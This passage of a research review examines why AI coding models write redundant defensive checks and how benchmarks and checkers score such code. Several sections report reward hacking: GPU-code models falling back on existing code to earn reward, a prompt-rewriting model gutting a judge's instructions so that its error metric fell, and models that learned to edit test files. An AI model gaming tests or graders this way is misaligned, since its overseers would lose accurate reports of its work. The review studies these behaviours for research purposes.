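These examples come from CWEval, a benchmark of 119 small tasks in five programming languages. A careless solution to any of the tasks would contain a security weakness, so some protection is always necessary. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed each kind of test. The figures for open models are averages over four models.

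| Method | Open models: works | Open models: secure | Open models: both | Sonnet 5.5: works | Sonnet 5.5: secure | Sonnet 5.5: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 73.0 | 54.2 | 51.7 | 84.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Task and related weaknesses | 69.5 | 70.4 | 61.9 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 86.6 |
| CodeGuarder | 60.1 | 59.6 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 69.6 |
| SecGent | 79.6 | 76.9 | 71.6 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 92.1 |

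The second method searches MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses for entries that resemble the task, then adds five of them to the prompt with an instruction to write secure code. For the open models, security rose by about 16 points and the share of working programs fell by about 3.5. CodeGuarder, which also supplies examples of vulnerable and repaired code, made the open models' programs somewhat more secure but broke so many that the share passing both security and functional tests hardly changed. With the second method, Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved in both security and the share of working programs.

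Sonnet 5.5 did show the trade-off in Claude Code. When Al Mamun and Uddin asked for secure code, the share of programs that were secure rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. Their comparison with SecGent implies that about 86.7% of programs passed both tests with the security prompt. Without the prompt, that share must have been at least 81.3%, and it can't have exceeded the 87.1% that passed the security test. The prompt may therefore have raised the share passing both tests by as much as five points, or not at all.

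SecGent, Al Mamun and Uddin's own method, has a model imagine an insecure solution to the task and uses that text to search for relevant weaknesses. It then writes one functional test and one security test before the program is written. If the program fails a test, the model can try up to twice to repair it, and SecGent keeps a repair only if it makes one test pass without breaking the other. An over-strict language check would fail the functional test if that test happened to include a list of languages.

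Much of the improvement seems to come from giving the model the right warning. For 89.1% of tasks, SecGent's five entries included the weakness that CWEval tests for, compared with 47.1% when the search used only the task description. The repairs increased the share of programs that passed both tests by up to 6.7%. Exact descriptions had also worked better than a vague warning in Ren and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT.

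Training can also reduce the trade-off between security and correctness. *DeepGuard* (2026) cites 2025 work by Dai and colleagues for the observation that making code more secure can make it less correct. With DeepGuard's own method, 80.76% of programs from a small Qwen model were both secure and correct, compared with 70.47% with an older technique, and there was little loss of correctness.

All these results depend on how the tests define valid input. *MACGen* (2026) acknowledges that the line between a necessary security measure and over-engineering is not always clear and suggests testing programs under different security assumptions. In the folder task, for example, refusing `/tmp/reports` is a mistake in a tool that people run on their own computers, but a public website might have good reason to confine visitors to one folder. CWEval's task set no such limit, so its test counts the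 restriction as an error.

### Running time

Few studies directly measure how much redundant checks slow down generated code. *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025) sorts the faults in 492 Python programs written by three small models into 19 types, none of which is redundant defensive checks. The closest types are steps that contribute nothing to the result, such as a needless type conversion (2.44% of programs), and unnecessarily repeated steps (5.28%). Slow algorithms were more common, at 18.5%. The study counts these faults but does not measure their effect on running time. It also lists missing exception handling as a fault, a type separated from other logic errors at the suggestion of surveyed programmers.

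Two studies did time protective code, but it was code that the programs needed. In both, models added checkpoints to long scientific computations, so that a program saves its state at intervals and can resume after a crash. In *Towards Transparent Checkpointing with AI-driven Code Generation* (2026), the checkpoints added essentially no running time. In *LLM Agents as Resilience Engineers for Scientific Applications* (2026), programs with checkpoints written by Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 usually ran within 3% of the original's time when nothing went wrong. When the researchers stopped the programs halfway, the originals lost at least half their running time, while the versions with checkpoints usually lost less than ten seconds.

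The earlier paper did find some excess caution in what the generated code saved to storage. For one application, the generated code saved 66 KB and the human version saved 6 KB. For another, the figures were 3 MB and 157 KB. The generated code saved diagnostic values that the human versions recalculate after a restart. The amounts are too small to matter on a modern computer.

Checkpoints run only occasionally, so these results don't show how much a check slows a loop when it runs on every pass. If the useful work in one pass takes time *w* and the check takes time *k*, the check adds a fraction *k*/*w* to the loop's running time. Suppose that testing a value's type in Python takes 50 nanoseconds and a database query takes 2 milliseconds. Adding the test to `get_price` then makes each lookup 0.0025% slower. Over a million lookups, it adds 0.05 seconds to more than half an hour of waiting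 for the database.

The same test can matter a great deal in an inner loop. Suppose the shop brightens its product photos with this code:

```python
for value in photo:
    if not isinstance(value, int): raise TypeError("not a number")
    result.append(value + 10)
```

If a photo has 12 million values and the useful work takes 100 nanoseconds for each, the loop takes 1.2 seconds without the test and 1.8 seconds with it. For 10,000 photos, the test increases the total from three hours and 20 minutes to five hours. If the program that loads the photos already guarantees whole numbers, the extra time is wasted. In a compiled language such as C or Rust, the compiler would determine the type before the program runs, so the test would add no running time.

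Some checks are slow because of what they do. An agent might add a query to confirm that an item exists before `get_price` fetches its price, which doubles the number of queries and adds more than half an hour to a million lookups. A check can also take much longer than the operation it protects. A program can find a number in a sorted list of a million with about 20 comparisons, by repeatedly checking the middle and discarding half the list. Confirming first that the list is sorted takes 999,999 comparisons. A function that does this on every call is tens of thousands of times slower than it needs to be, and a test with a list of ten numbers would not reveal the problem.

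## How training could produce the habit, and what training experiments show

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection that includes public code. Its developers then train it on worked examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader can be a set of tests, an LLM judge, or a model that predicts which answer human raters would choose. Any of these stages could lead a model to write misplaced checks. Its working conditions could too, since a model that has to write a single function often can't see the code that will call it.

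### Four possible causes

| Possible cause | How it would work | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards from tests | A handler can turn a failed test into a pass, and a needless check costs nothing | Handlers become more common during reinforcement learning, mostly in code that can fail |
| Raters or judges who favor careful-looking code | Code with more checks scores higher, needed or not | Checks increase even where nothing can fail |
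| Training examples | The model imitates tutorials and public code full of handlers | The habit exists before reinforcement learning starts |
| Missing context | The model guards against anything an unknown caller might do | Redundant checks disappear once the model sees the callers |

Several of these explanations could be true together. For example, a model might pick up handlers from tutorials and keep them because no test penalizes them.

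Tutorials are a plausible source of the habit because a lesson on reading files often wraps each read in a handler that prints a message, and a ten-line example has no caller to pass the error to. Models could also learn it from working projects, since Cotroneo and colleagues found overly broad catches in human-written Java. But imitation alone doesn't explain the timing well. ChatGPT had also learned from public code, yet in 2023 it left exceptions unhandled in most of Ren and colleagues' exercises. The complaints about too many handlers came later, when companies were using more reinforcement learning to train coding models. The training data also changed in those years, so the timing is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning contributed.

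Missing context could easily explain extra checks in isolated exercises. It is a weaker explanation for coding agents, which can search the project and open the calling code.

### How a test reward favors handlers

A made-up example shows how rewards from tests could encourage error handlers. Suppose 30% of the runs of a model's code hit an unexpected error, perhaps because the model got a database column's name wrong. The test always fails if the code lets the error through, but it passes half the time if the code catches the error and returns a substitute value, because some tests check only that a page loads or that the result is a number. Runs without an error always pass. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0.

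| | Reward if no error arises (70% of runs) | Average reward if an error arises (30% of runs) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handler | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Handler with a fallback | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

If errors arise with probability *q* and the substitute passes with probability *s*, the handler adds *q* × *s* to the expected reward, which is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 here. The reward does not depend on whether the substitute is a sensible value.

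If no error can arise, *q* is 0 and so is the difference in reward. Many reinforcement learning methods have the model attempt the same task several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the average. If every attempt passes, with or without a redundant check, none scores above average, so the model gets no training signal to leave the check out.

The habit can also spread from code that needs a handler to code that doesn't. If only 20% of functions can fail in the way described, and the model can't tell which ones, putting a handler in every function raises the average reward by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, even though four in five of the handlers are useless. A penalty of more than 0.03 per handler would outweigh this gain, but ordinary tests don't penalize handlers.

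The argument depends on what the tests check for. Suppose that in 40% of the runs with an error, the test requires the code to raise an exception. Letting every error through then earns 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.82. Catching every error passes half of the other 60%, which earns 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.79. Training on such tests would discourage adding the handler. AI companies rarely publish the tests they train on, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to reality.

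*Kevin* (2025) and *AutoTriton* (2025) report that models trained by reinforcement learning to write code for graphics processors earned reward by falling back on existing code when their own was broken or incomplete. This fits Goedecke's guess that agents learn to write fallbacks because code with fallbacks is more likely to succeed.

A silent fallback can distort a score even when nobody is training a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model, the judge, rated codebases from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. In an early version, the second model replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the surrounding software caught the errors and filled in a 3 for every quality. Because 3 was closer to the human average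 than the judge's earlier ratings, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system kept the useless instructions as an improvement.

### Judges and careful-looking code

If people or LLM judges give higher scores to code that looks careful, training would directly reward redundant checks. There is limited evidence that LLM judges do this. According to *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), Tong and Zhang found in 2024 that an LLM evaluator was too strict on partially correct code, partly because it called for unnecessary error handling. Training a model on that evaluator's scores would reward it for adding such handling.

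*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* also describes a more recent test in which twelve models reviewed correct and faulty circuit designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. Reviewers that often reject correct work could encourage a model to add a check for every possible objection, though the rejections in this test may not have been about missing checks.

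A judge can also mistake a swallowed exception for good practice. One of Wahi's judges gave 4 out of 5 to code that silently discarded every error, and described the error handling as defensive. A reward based on this judge would favor the most harmful kind of handler. But this is a single case, and Wahi's reference scores are imperfect because engineers scored only 15 of the 54 codebases and a model scored the rest.

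Other superficial features affect judges. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that judges were more favorable to code that declared itself correct, and that using a larger model did not reliably prevent this bias. A needless handler might have a similar effect. Researchers could easily test this by showing a judge two programs that differ only in one redundant check and comparing the scores.

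### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Even if a grader favors defensive code, a model might not follow the grader when users want something else. The code alone can't settle this, because a model that writes try-except blocks for its score produces the same code as one that writes them for its users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research distinguished these motives by changing a model's beliefs about its grader and checking whether its code changed.

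The researchers used a language model to write thousands of false documents, including memos, news articles and company style guides. In one set, OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to try-except blocks, while users want code that fails fast. In the other, the grader favors code that fails fast, while users want try-except blocks. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, with about 9,200 documents per copy, and gave both copies the same coding tasks. The documents describe the preferences of the grader and users but never show a model acting on them, so the model has no behavior to imitate. Each set covers two parties with opposing preferences because in earlier trials, models trained on documents about only one party attributed the same preferences to the others.

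In this experiment, the defensive style catches specific exceptions and returns a fallback, while the opposite style stops the program with an assertion or an exception. The experiment also covered the choice between single and double quotation marks and the choice between two ways of building a list. Højmark and colleagues chose all three as matters of taste with no correct answer. That is true of quotation marks, but a handler that returns a fallback changes what the program does.

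To measure the effect, let *R*₁ be the share of programs in the defensive style when the documents say that the grader rewards it and the other party does not want it. Let *R*₂ be the same share when the documents reverse the two. The log-odds gap is

Δ = logit(*R*₁) − logit(*R*₂), where logit(*R*) = log(*R* / (1 − *R*)).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the other party. For example, if *R*₁ were 80% and *R*₂ were 40%, the gap would be log(4) − log(0.67), or about 1.8. Højmark and colleagues use log-odds because a share close to 0% or 100% can't move much in percentage points, even if the model is very sensitive to the grader.

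The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The documents covered the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a comparison, an invented European law. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. The copies then took 14 coding evaluations. One was a set of short Python tasks, and another was a set of programming exercises that the model solved as an agent. The other 12 combined coding with a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a report, but only the style of the code counted toward the gap.

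The gaps in the grader's favor over users, leadership and the law all grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, averaged over the three styles and 14 evaluations. The estimated probability of a real increase was 1.000 for each. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

The increase was very clear on the short Python tasks but uncertain on the agent exercises, where the probability was between 0.60 and 0.81. This weakens the result for coding agents, because the exercises resemble their everyday work more closely than any of the other 13 evaluations do.

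Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often in their written reasoning, so better recall might explain the trend. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly, and the gap still grew. But few answers from the earliest checkpoint met this condition.

A bigger difficulty is that the trend did not appear when the researchers stated the preferences in the prompt instead of using documents. Both the early and the late checkpoint leaned toward the grader, but the late one did not consistently lean further. Højmark and colleagues think that later checkpoints are more likely to recognize such a prompt as a test, which makes their answers harder to interpret. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a rising trend still depends on one method.

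### Results for the defensive style alone

The o3 trend is an average over three styles, so it can't show how much defensive coding contributed. Højmark and colleagues compared the styles separately in three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They trained one to favor the grader, one users and one leadership, then applied the document method to each. On short Python tasks, each version's largest gap for defensive coding was in favor of the party it had been trained to favor. The version trained to favor leadership read documents saying that leadership wanted try-except blocks. When asked to replace the word "bad" with "good" in a list of sentences, it planned a separate handler for each layer of the function.

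The gaps for the three styles tended to rise and fall together. In these three versions, the correlations between styles ranged from 0.54 to 1.00, although each is based on only three points. This makes it more likely that defensive coding was part of the o3 trend, but the evidence is indirect and comes from a different model.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained to pass unit tests and that had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On the short tasks, both models followed the grader more than their unmodified versions did, including in the defensive style. But one of them, based on Kimi K2.5, almost never wrote try-except blocks in an evaluation about keeping a promise, whatever the documents said. A model's response to its grader can therefore vary a lot between kinds of task.

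Before any training on documents, the share of o3's answers to the short tasks that used try-except was about equally close to one end of the scale at all four checkpoints. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed the habit very little on these tasks, even as the model became more sensitive to its grader. The reward calculation predicts this for simple tasks, where errors are rare. But the result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning adds error handlers to every kind of code.

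The experiment suggests that if a grader rewarded defensive code, more training could make a model more likely to write it against users' wishes. It does not show whether real graders reward defensive code, because the researchers invented the preferences in the documents. Højmark and colleagues' evidence of an increase comes from only one training run, and most of their tasks were short.

### Repairs much larger than the bug

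*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) measured unneeded code in bug fixes. The researchers took 400 Python problems with correct solutions and automatically inserted one or two small bugs into each solution, such as changing `<` to `<=`. They therefore knew the smallest correct fix, which was to reverse the change. The functions average about ten lines, and half the fixes change a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark).

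Let *C* be the function with the bug, *G* the known fix and *M* the model's repair. The distance *d* between two versions is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. The excess distance is

*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*).

Suppose the function has 100 tokens and the known fix replaces one, so *d*(*G*, *C*) is 0.01. If a model makes the same fix and adds a 60-token input check, *d*(*M*, *C*) is 61/160, or about 0.38. The excess distance is therefore about 0.37.

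In one task, a function needed a one-line correction to a boundary. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input validation, type conversion and handling of missing numbers. Both its version and the one-line fix passed all five tests.

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 models and settings. They first asked each model to "Fix and complete my function", then repeated the request with an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible. The table shows some of the models without extended reasoning. The distances cover only repairs that passed the tests.

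| Model | Pass rate | Excess distance | Pass rate with instruction | Excess distance with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 77.0% | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 78.2% | 0.285 |
| Average of all 50 settings | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

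The instruction reduced the excess distance in all 50 settings and raised the pass rate in 40, so models can evidently make smaller repairs than they do by default. The word "complete" in the original request may have encouraged some additions, although it appeared in both versions. Neither extended reasoning nor a larger model from the same family reliably made repairs smaller.

Much of the extra code was defensive. GPT-5.5 labeled the 530 most extreme passing repairs from five models, those with an excess distance of at least 0.5, and found broad validation, checks or fallbacks in 64.2%. GPT-5.5 had itself written about 40% of these repairs, and 53.0% of the rest had defensive additions. When it labeled all 8,195 passing repairs from the same models, it found added defensive code in about a quarter.

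Some of these additions are justified. Nearly 23% of the inserted bugs altered a check for an edge case, so restoring a check was sometimes the right fix. A damaged check may also be a sign that others are missing. In a manual review of 100 passing repairs with large excess distances, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

Every model received the same functions without any callers, so missing context may explain why models add checks at all, but it can't explain why GPT-5.5's excess distance was four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. The two companies probably also train on much of the same public code, so differences in later training are a more likely explanation, though differences in their private data could matter too.

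Zhu and colleagues also had three experienced developers compare pairs of passing repairs. The developers' judgments matched the ranking by excess distance in about 95% of decided cases on which repair was easier to review, and in about 97% on which was more faithful to the original. This gives little support to the idea that human raters favor bulky code. But the developers were asked specifically about ease of review and faithfulness, and raters asked which answer is better overall might still be impressed by extra checks.

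### Training a model to change less

Zhu and colleagues then tried to train the habit out of a small open model, Qwen3-4B. They used 4,141 programs with inserted bugs and compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning on exact fixes trains the model to reproduce the known minimal repair.
- Supervised fine-tuning on selected repairs has the model write eight repairs per program and trains it on the passing ones with the smallest edits.
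- Preference training shows the model its smallest and largest passing repairs and trains it to favor the smaller.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write 16 repairs per program and scores each one for passing the tests and for the size of the edit.

The table shows results on the bug types used in training and on 20 new types. The last column is the score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding benchmark, where the model scored 32.6% before training.

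| Method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess distance, new bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, exact fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised, selected repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model that learned exact fixes did very well on familiar bugs but failed on more than half of the new ones. Its tiny excess distance is misleading because it covers only the repairs that worked. The model probably learned to recognize and reverse a fixed list of bugs, which doesn't help with other bugs. With reinforcement learning, the model could fix each bug in its own way and still earn a good score for a small edit. Training could therefore make the model's edits smaller without replacing its ways of finding bugs.

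Two further results support this explanation. Reinforcement learning worked almost as well when Zhu and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged, which suggests that the model was learning a preference more than a new skill. With eight attempts per program, the excess distance was 0.030, though the pass rate fell slightly to 76.3%, so the advantage wasn't due to the larger number of attempts.

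A passing repair received a reward of 0.1 − *E*, and a failed repair received −0.2. The earlier example, with a 60-token input check, would score about −0.27, which is lower than the score for a failed repair.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a version with a reward for correctness alone. On new bugs, its pass rate was 73.5% and its excess distance was 0.189, almost four times that of the version trained with the full reward. This is the most direct experimental evidence for one part of the reward argument, that a reward for passing tests can leave a lot of unneeded code in place. It doesn't show that such a reward creates the habit. Fallbacks may also have little chance to earn reward on these problems, since a made-up result seldom passes a test that compares exact outputs.

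A reward for small edits is also a crude remedy for misplaced checks, because it penalizes adding a missing security check as heavily as adding a redundant one. Suppose a model has to correct a misspelled table name in `get_price`, where the item number comes from a web address without any validation. The reward would discourage the model from adding the validation. Zhu and colleagues limit their claims to small repairs, where the surrounding code is correct.

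The preference for small edits carried over to real Java bugs made by human programmers. The 4B model's average edit fell from 51.9 tokens to 35.3, and its pass rate stayed about the same (7.4% before training and 7.0% after). Because so few repairs succeeded, the result is weak evidence of how larger models would behave in real projects.

### Which causes fit the evidence

The best-supported explanation is that models learn a general habit of writing robust-looking code, and rewards from tests don't discourage it where it isn't needed. The calculation shows why this would happen, and over-editing persisted when Zhu and colleagues trained with a reward for correctness alone. The evidence that test rewards increase fallbacks is narrower, since it comes mainly from code for graphics processors, where fallbacks were an easy way to pass the tests.

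Judges could explain some of the differences between companies' models, particularly since some automatic code checkers also reward guards, but the only direct evidence so far is one finding from 2024 and Wahi's example. Models could have first learned the habit from training examples, but the missing handlers in ChatGPT's early code suggest that imitation isn't enough to explain it. Missing context probably leads models to add checks to isolated functions, but it doesn't explain why some models add so many more than others.

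Researchers could separate these causes by training several copies of one model on the same tasks from real projects. One copy would receive rewards only for passing ordinary tests. A second would also receive scores from an LLM judge, and a third would train on tests that often require the code to raise an exception. The researchers would count needed and redundant checks separately, before reinforcement learning and at regular intervals during it. The calling code would be visible in half of the tasks and hidden in the rest.

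Redundant checks at the start would suggest that the habit came from the training examples. If ordinary tests encourage handlers, the first copy should write more of them over time and the third should write fewer. An increase only in the second copy would suggest that the judge is responsible. If redundant checks drop when the callers are visible, the size of the drop would show how much missing context contributes. The experiment would need tasks for which the researchers already know which checks the program needs.

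## How present benchmarks and checkers score defensive code

Most benchmarks don't record which checks their programs need. They score defensive code indirectly, by running tests, searching the code for patterns or asking a reviewer. Depending on the method, a needless or missing check can raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### What tests detect

Suppose the shop has three tests for `get_price`, and a programmer tries them on four versions of the function.

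| Version of `get_price` | An ordinary item costs $20 | A free sample costs $0 | A failed query raises an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeats a test that the caller has already made | pass | pass | pass |
| Rejects "empty" prices, including 0 | pass | fail | pass |
| Catches every exception and returns 0 | pass | pass | fail |

No test of the shop's behavior would expose the repeated check, because the check never changes a result. The other two faults show up only if somebody has written a test that triggers them.

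Missing checks escape in the same way, and SWE-bench's tests mostly cover the failures that the projects' developers had in mind.

Such tests can also reject code that contains a reasonable check. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from real pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change. For example, if the developers' function raises a `ValueError` for a bad item number and the test requires that exception, an agent's function that raises a `TypeError` fails, even if the request didn't specify which exception to use.

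### A checker that preferred generated code to engineers' code

Static checkers can find a missing null test that no test input would expose. But the reason a check can be left out is often in another function, where a simple checker doesn't look. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem while building a coding assistant for car software at Amazon Web Services and the automotive supplier AUMOVIO.

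The dataset contains more than 6,000 C and C++ functions from AUMOVIO's production code, with 822 held back for evaluation (574 in C and 248 in C++). For each of these 822, a model wrote the body from the function's name and inputs, its documentation, its safety requirements and descriptions of the functions it could call. The human version was the code AUMOVIO's engineers had written before the assistant existed.

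The checkers search for text patterns that AUMOVIO's engineers consider important. The "coding" rules, 57 for C and 107 for C++, cover practices such as testing a pointer before using it, staying within a buffer's bounds and handling error returns. (A pointer holds the location of some data, and using a null pointer typically crashes the program.) The "architecture" rules, 37 for C and 30 for C++, cover how the software's modules and layers fit together. Zinovyeva and colleagues left out every rule that required following data from one function to another, because a text pattern can't do that.

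The table gives the average number of violations per function, so lower is better.

| Who wrote the code | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
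| Amazon Nova Pro, prompted | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In C, the engineers scored worse than every model on both sets of rules. Taken at face value, these results mean that a mid-sized open model writes better C for cars than engineers whose code is already used in them.

Zinovyeva and colleagues reject that reading. The generated functions they inspected contained null tests on pointer inputs, explicit bounds checks and explicit error returns, which are the patterns the checkers reward. The engineers often left out a null test because a caller, or a precondition of the whole module, already guaranteed that the pointer was not null, but the checkers counted a missing test as a violation with or without such a guarantee.

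For example, suppose a function receives a pointer from outside, checks it for null and passes it to three helper functions. An engineer writes only that one check, while a model that writes each function separately writes four. The checker reports three violations in the engineer's code and none in the model's, although a null pointer can't reach the helpers in either version. Meyer wanted each condition checked in one place only, and this scoring penalizes code that does that. In a car, the extra checks also take up scarce memory, and each added branch makes it harder for engineers to work out the longest time a function can take, which they must do.

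In C++, the engineers had the fewest coding violations, at 0.84 per function, and ranked second on architecture. Zinovyeva and colleagues explain that their C++ rules give more weight to AUMOVIO's own conventions for interfaces and structure. The engineers follow these conventions out of habit, while adding a guard to every function earns little credit under the rules. The fine-tuned model that came closest to the engineers was trained on AUMOVIO's code with near-duplicates removed, which fits this explanation. However, the ordinary fine-tuned model did no better than the prompted one.

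The explanation of the C result is plausible, but it is based on reading some of the outputs. Nobody counted how many of the engineers' 2.45 violations concerned conditions that other code guaranteed, so some may have been real omissions. The models also had the complete rules in their prompts, with examples of compliant code, which must have helped with rules that a single function can satisfy. Because the researchers neither compiled nor tested the code, the scores don't show which version works. The scores were also more favorable than the opinions of the nine AUMOVIO developers who tried the assistant for two weeks, only one of whom said its code always conformed to the rules.

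A stricter definition of a fault avoids the problem. AI Engineer (2025) describes a benchmark of software bugs that includes only defects with a concrete consequence, such as a crash or lost data. A missing bounds check does not qualify if every caller passes input that is within bounds. Applying this rule requires reading the callers, which takes much more work than matching a text pattern.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the patch

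A project's maintainers usually know what its callers guarantee. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 47 patches by developers and 296 by five models, without knowing which were which. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any request.

Because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the developer patches, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore scores 50%. Before this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 34.9 percentage points lower than their scores on SWE-bench's tests. After it, the gap was still 24.2 points, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

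Maintainers could choose from three reasons for objecting to a patch: it did not properly solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality. Poor quality included wordy code and departures from the project's standards. No reason was specific to error handling. A maintainer who objected to redundant null tests would presumably have chosen poor quality, and one who noticed a missing check would have said that the patch did not solve the problem. The results therefore can't show how often either objection came up. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models. Zhu and colleagues later found a similar difference in over-editing between newer models from the two companies.

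Human review is also noisy. The maintainers rated about 85% of the developer patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, but accepted far fewer. Much of the disagreement was evidently over small matters, which could include a single unnecessary check. METR adds that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after a review, and that better prompts might fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

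### FrontierCode

A maintainer can't review every run of a benchmark, but can write down in advance what a good patch needs. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that takes this approach, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. Every task has its own criteria. Some are ordinary tests, and others limit which files a patch may touch or how many lines it may add. An LLM judge reads the patch to assess matters such as readability.

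The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a programmer later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the new place. A blocker prohibited writing the other lines directly, so the patch scored zero. A blocker could also catch a misplaced check that works today but causes trouble later, which tests of present behavior can't do.

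Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps most of this method, but has larger tasks, 43% more blockers and more emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness. Thoroughness criteria cover things the agent should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the request reports a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. At the October launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%.

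Neither announcement lists needless checks among the things that lower a score. They could still cost points if the judge finds the patch hard to read or if they take it over a size limit. A missing check can cost far more, because a blocker may require it. Suppose a patch would otherwise score 80 points, and a needless check would cost it 5 for readability. An agent isn't sure whether the check is needed, and puts the probability that a blocker requires it at *r*. Adding the check gives the higher expected score when

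80*r* > 5(1 − *r*),

which is true whenever *r* is above about 6%. With weights like these, an agent that wants a high score should add a check even if it is probably useless. The advice changes if the check would break a size limit that is itself a blocker.

Real maintainers may well have the same priorities, since an unvalidated input can do more damage than an extra line. But these priorities make a high score better evidence that a model is careful than that it avoids unnecessary code. Outsiders can't tell how many criteria concern defensive checks, because Lu and colleagues kept the tasks private to keep models from training on them.

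FrontierCode doesn't assume that the developers' patch is perfect. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition changed the reference solution from the one the project merged, often after an audit found an edge case the developers had missed. One audit found a security hole in a project's own code. The judges who labeled patches "overly defensive" for Wang and colleagues had to assume that the developers had missed no such problems. FrontierCode's task writers also try to write a valid solution that differs from the reference, and they loosen the criteria if it fails, so a sensible precaution that the developers didn't take is less likely to lose points.

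### SlopCodeBench and repeated edits

Some benchmarks count defensive code against an agent. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens to a program as an agent keeps extending it. ("Slop" is slang for bulky, low-quality AI output.) It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for other programming languages, then for more complex searches. The agent never sees the tests and has to build on its own earlier code. No agent solved a whole problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages.

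Alongside the tests, the benchmark measures verbosity:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines of code).

SlopCodeBench's verbosity measure includes 137 patterns drawn from agents' code, standard advice and complaints on social media. An early post about the benchmark described verbosity as "overly defensive code and redundant anti-patterns", and the released checker has rules for defensive guards. Like the bloat ratio and necessity precision, the measure does not count missing checks.

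One of the printed examples of verbose code shows how hard it is to judge a check by its form. Simplified, it reads:

```python
for file in files:
    rules = [r for r in all_rules if file.language in r.languages]
    if not rules: continue
    matches = search(read(file), rules)
    if not matches: continue
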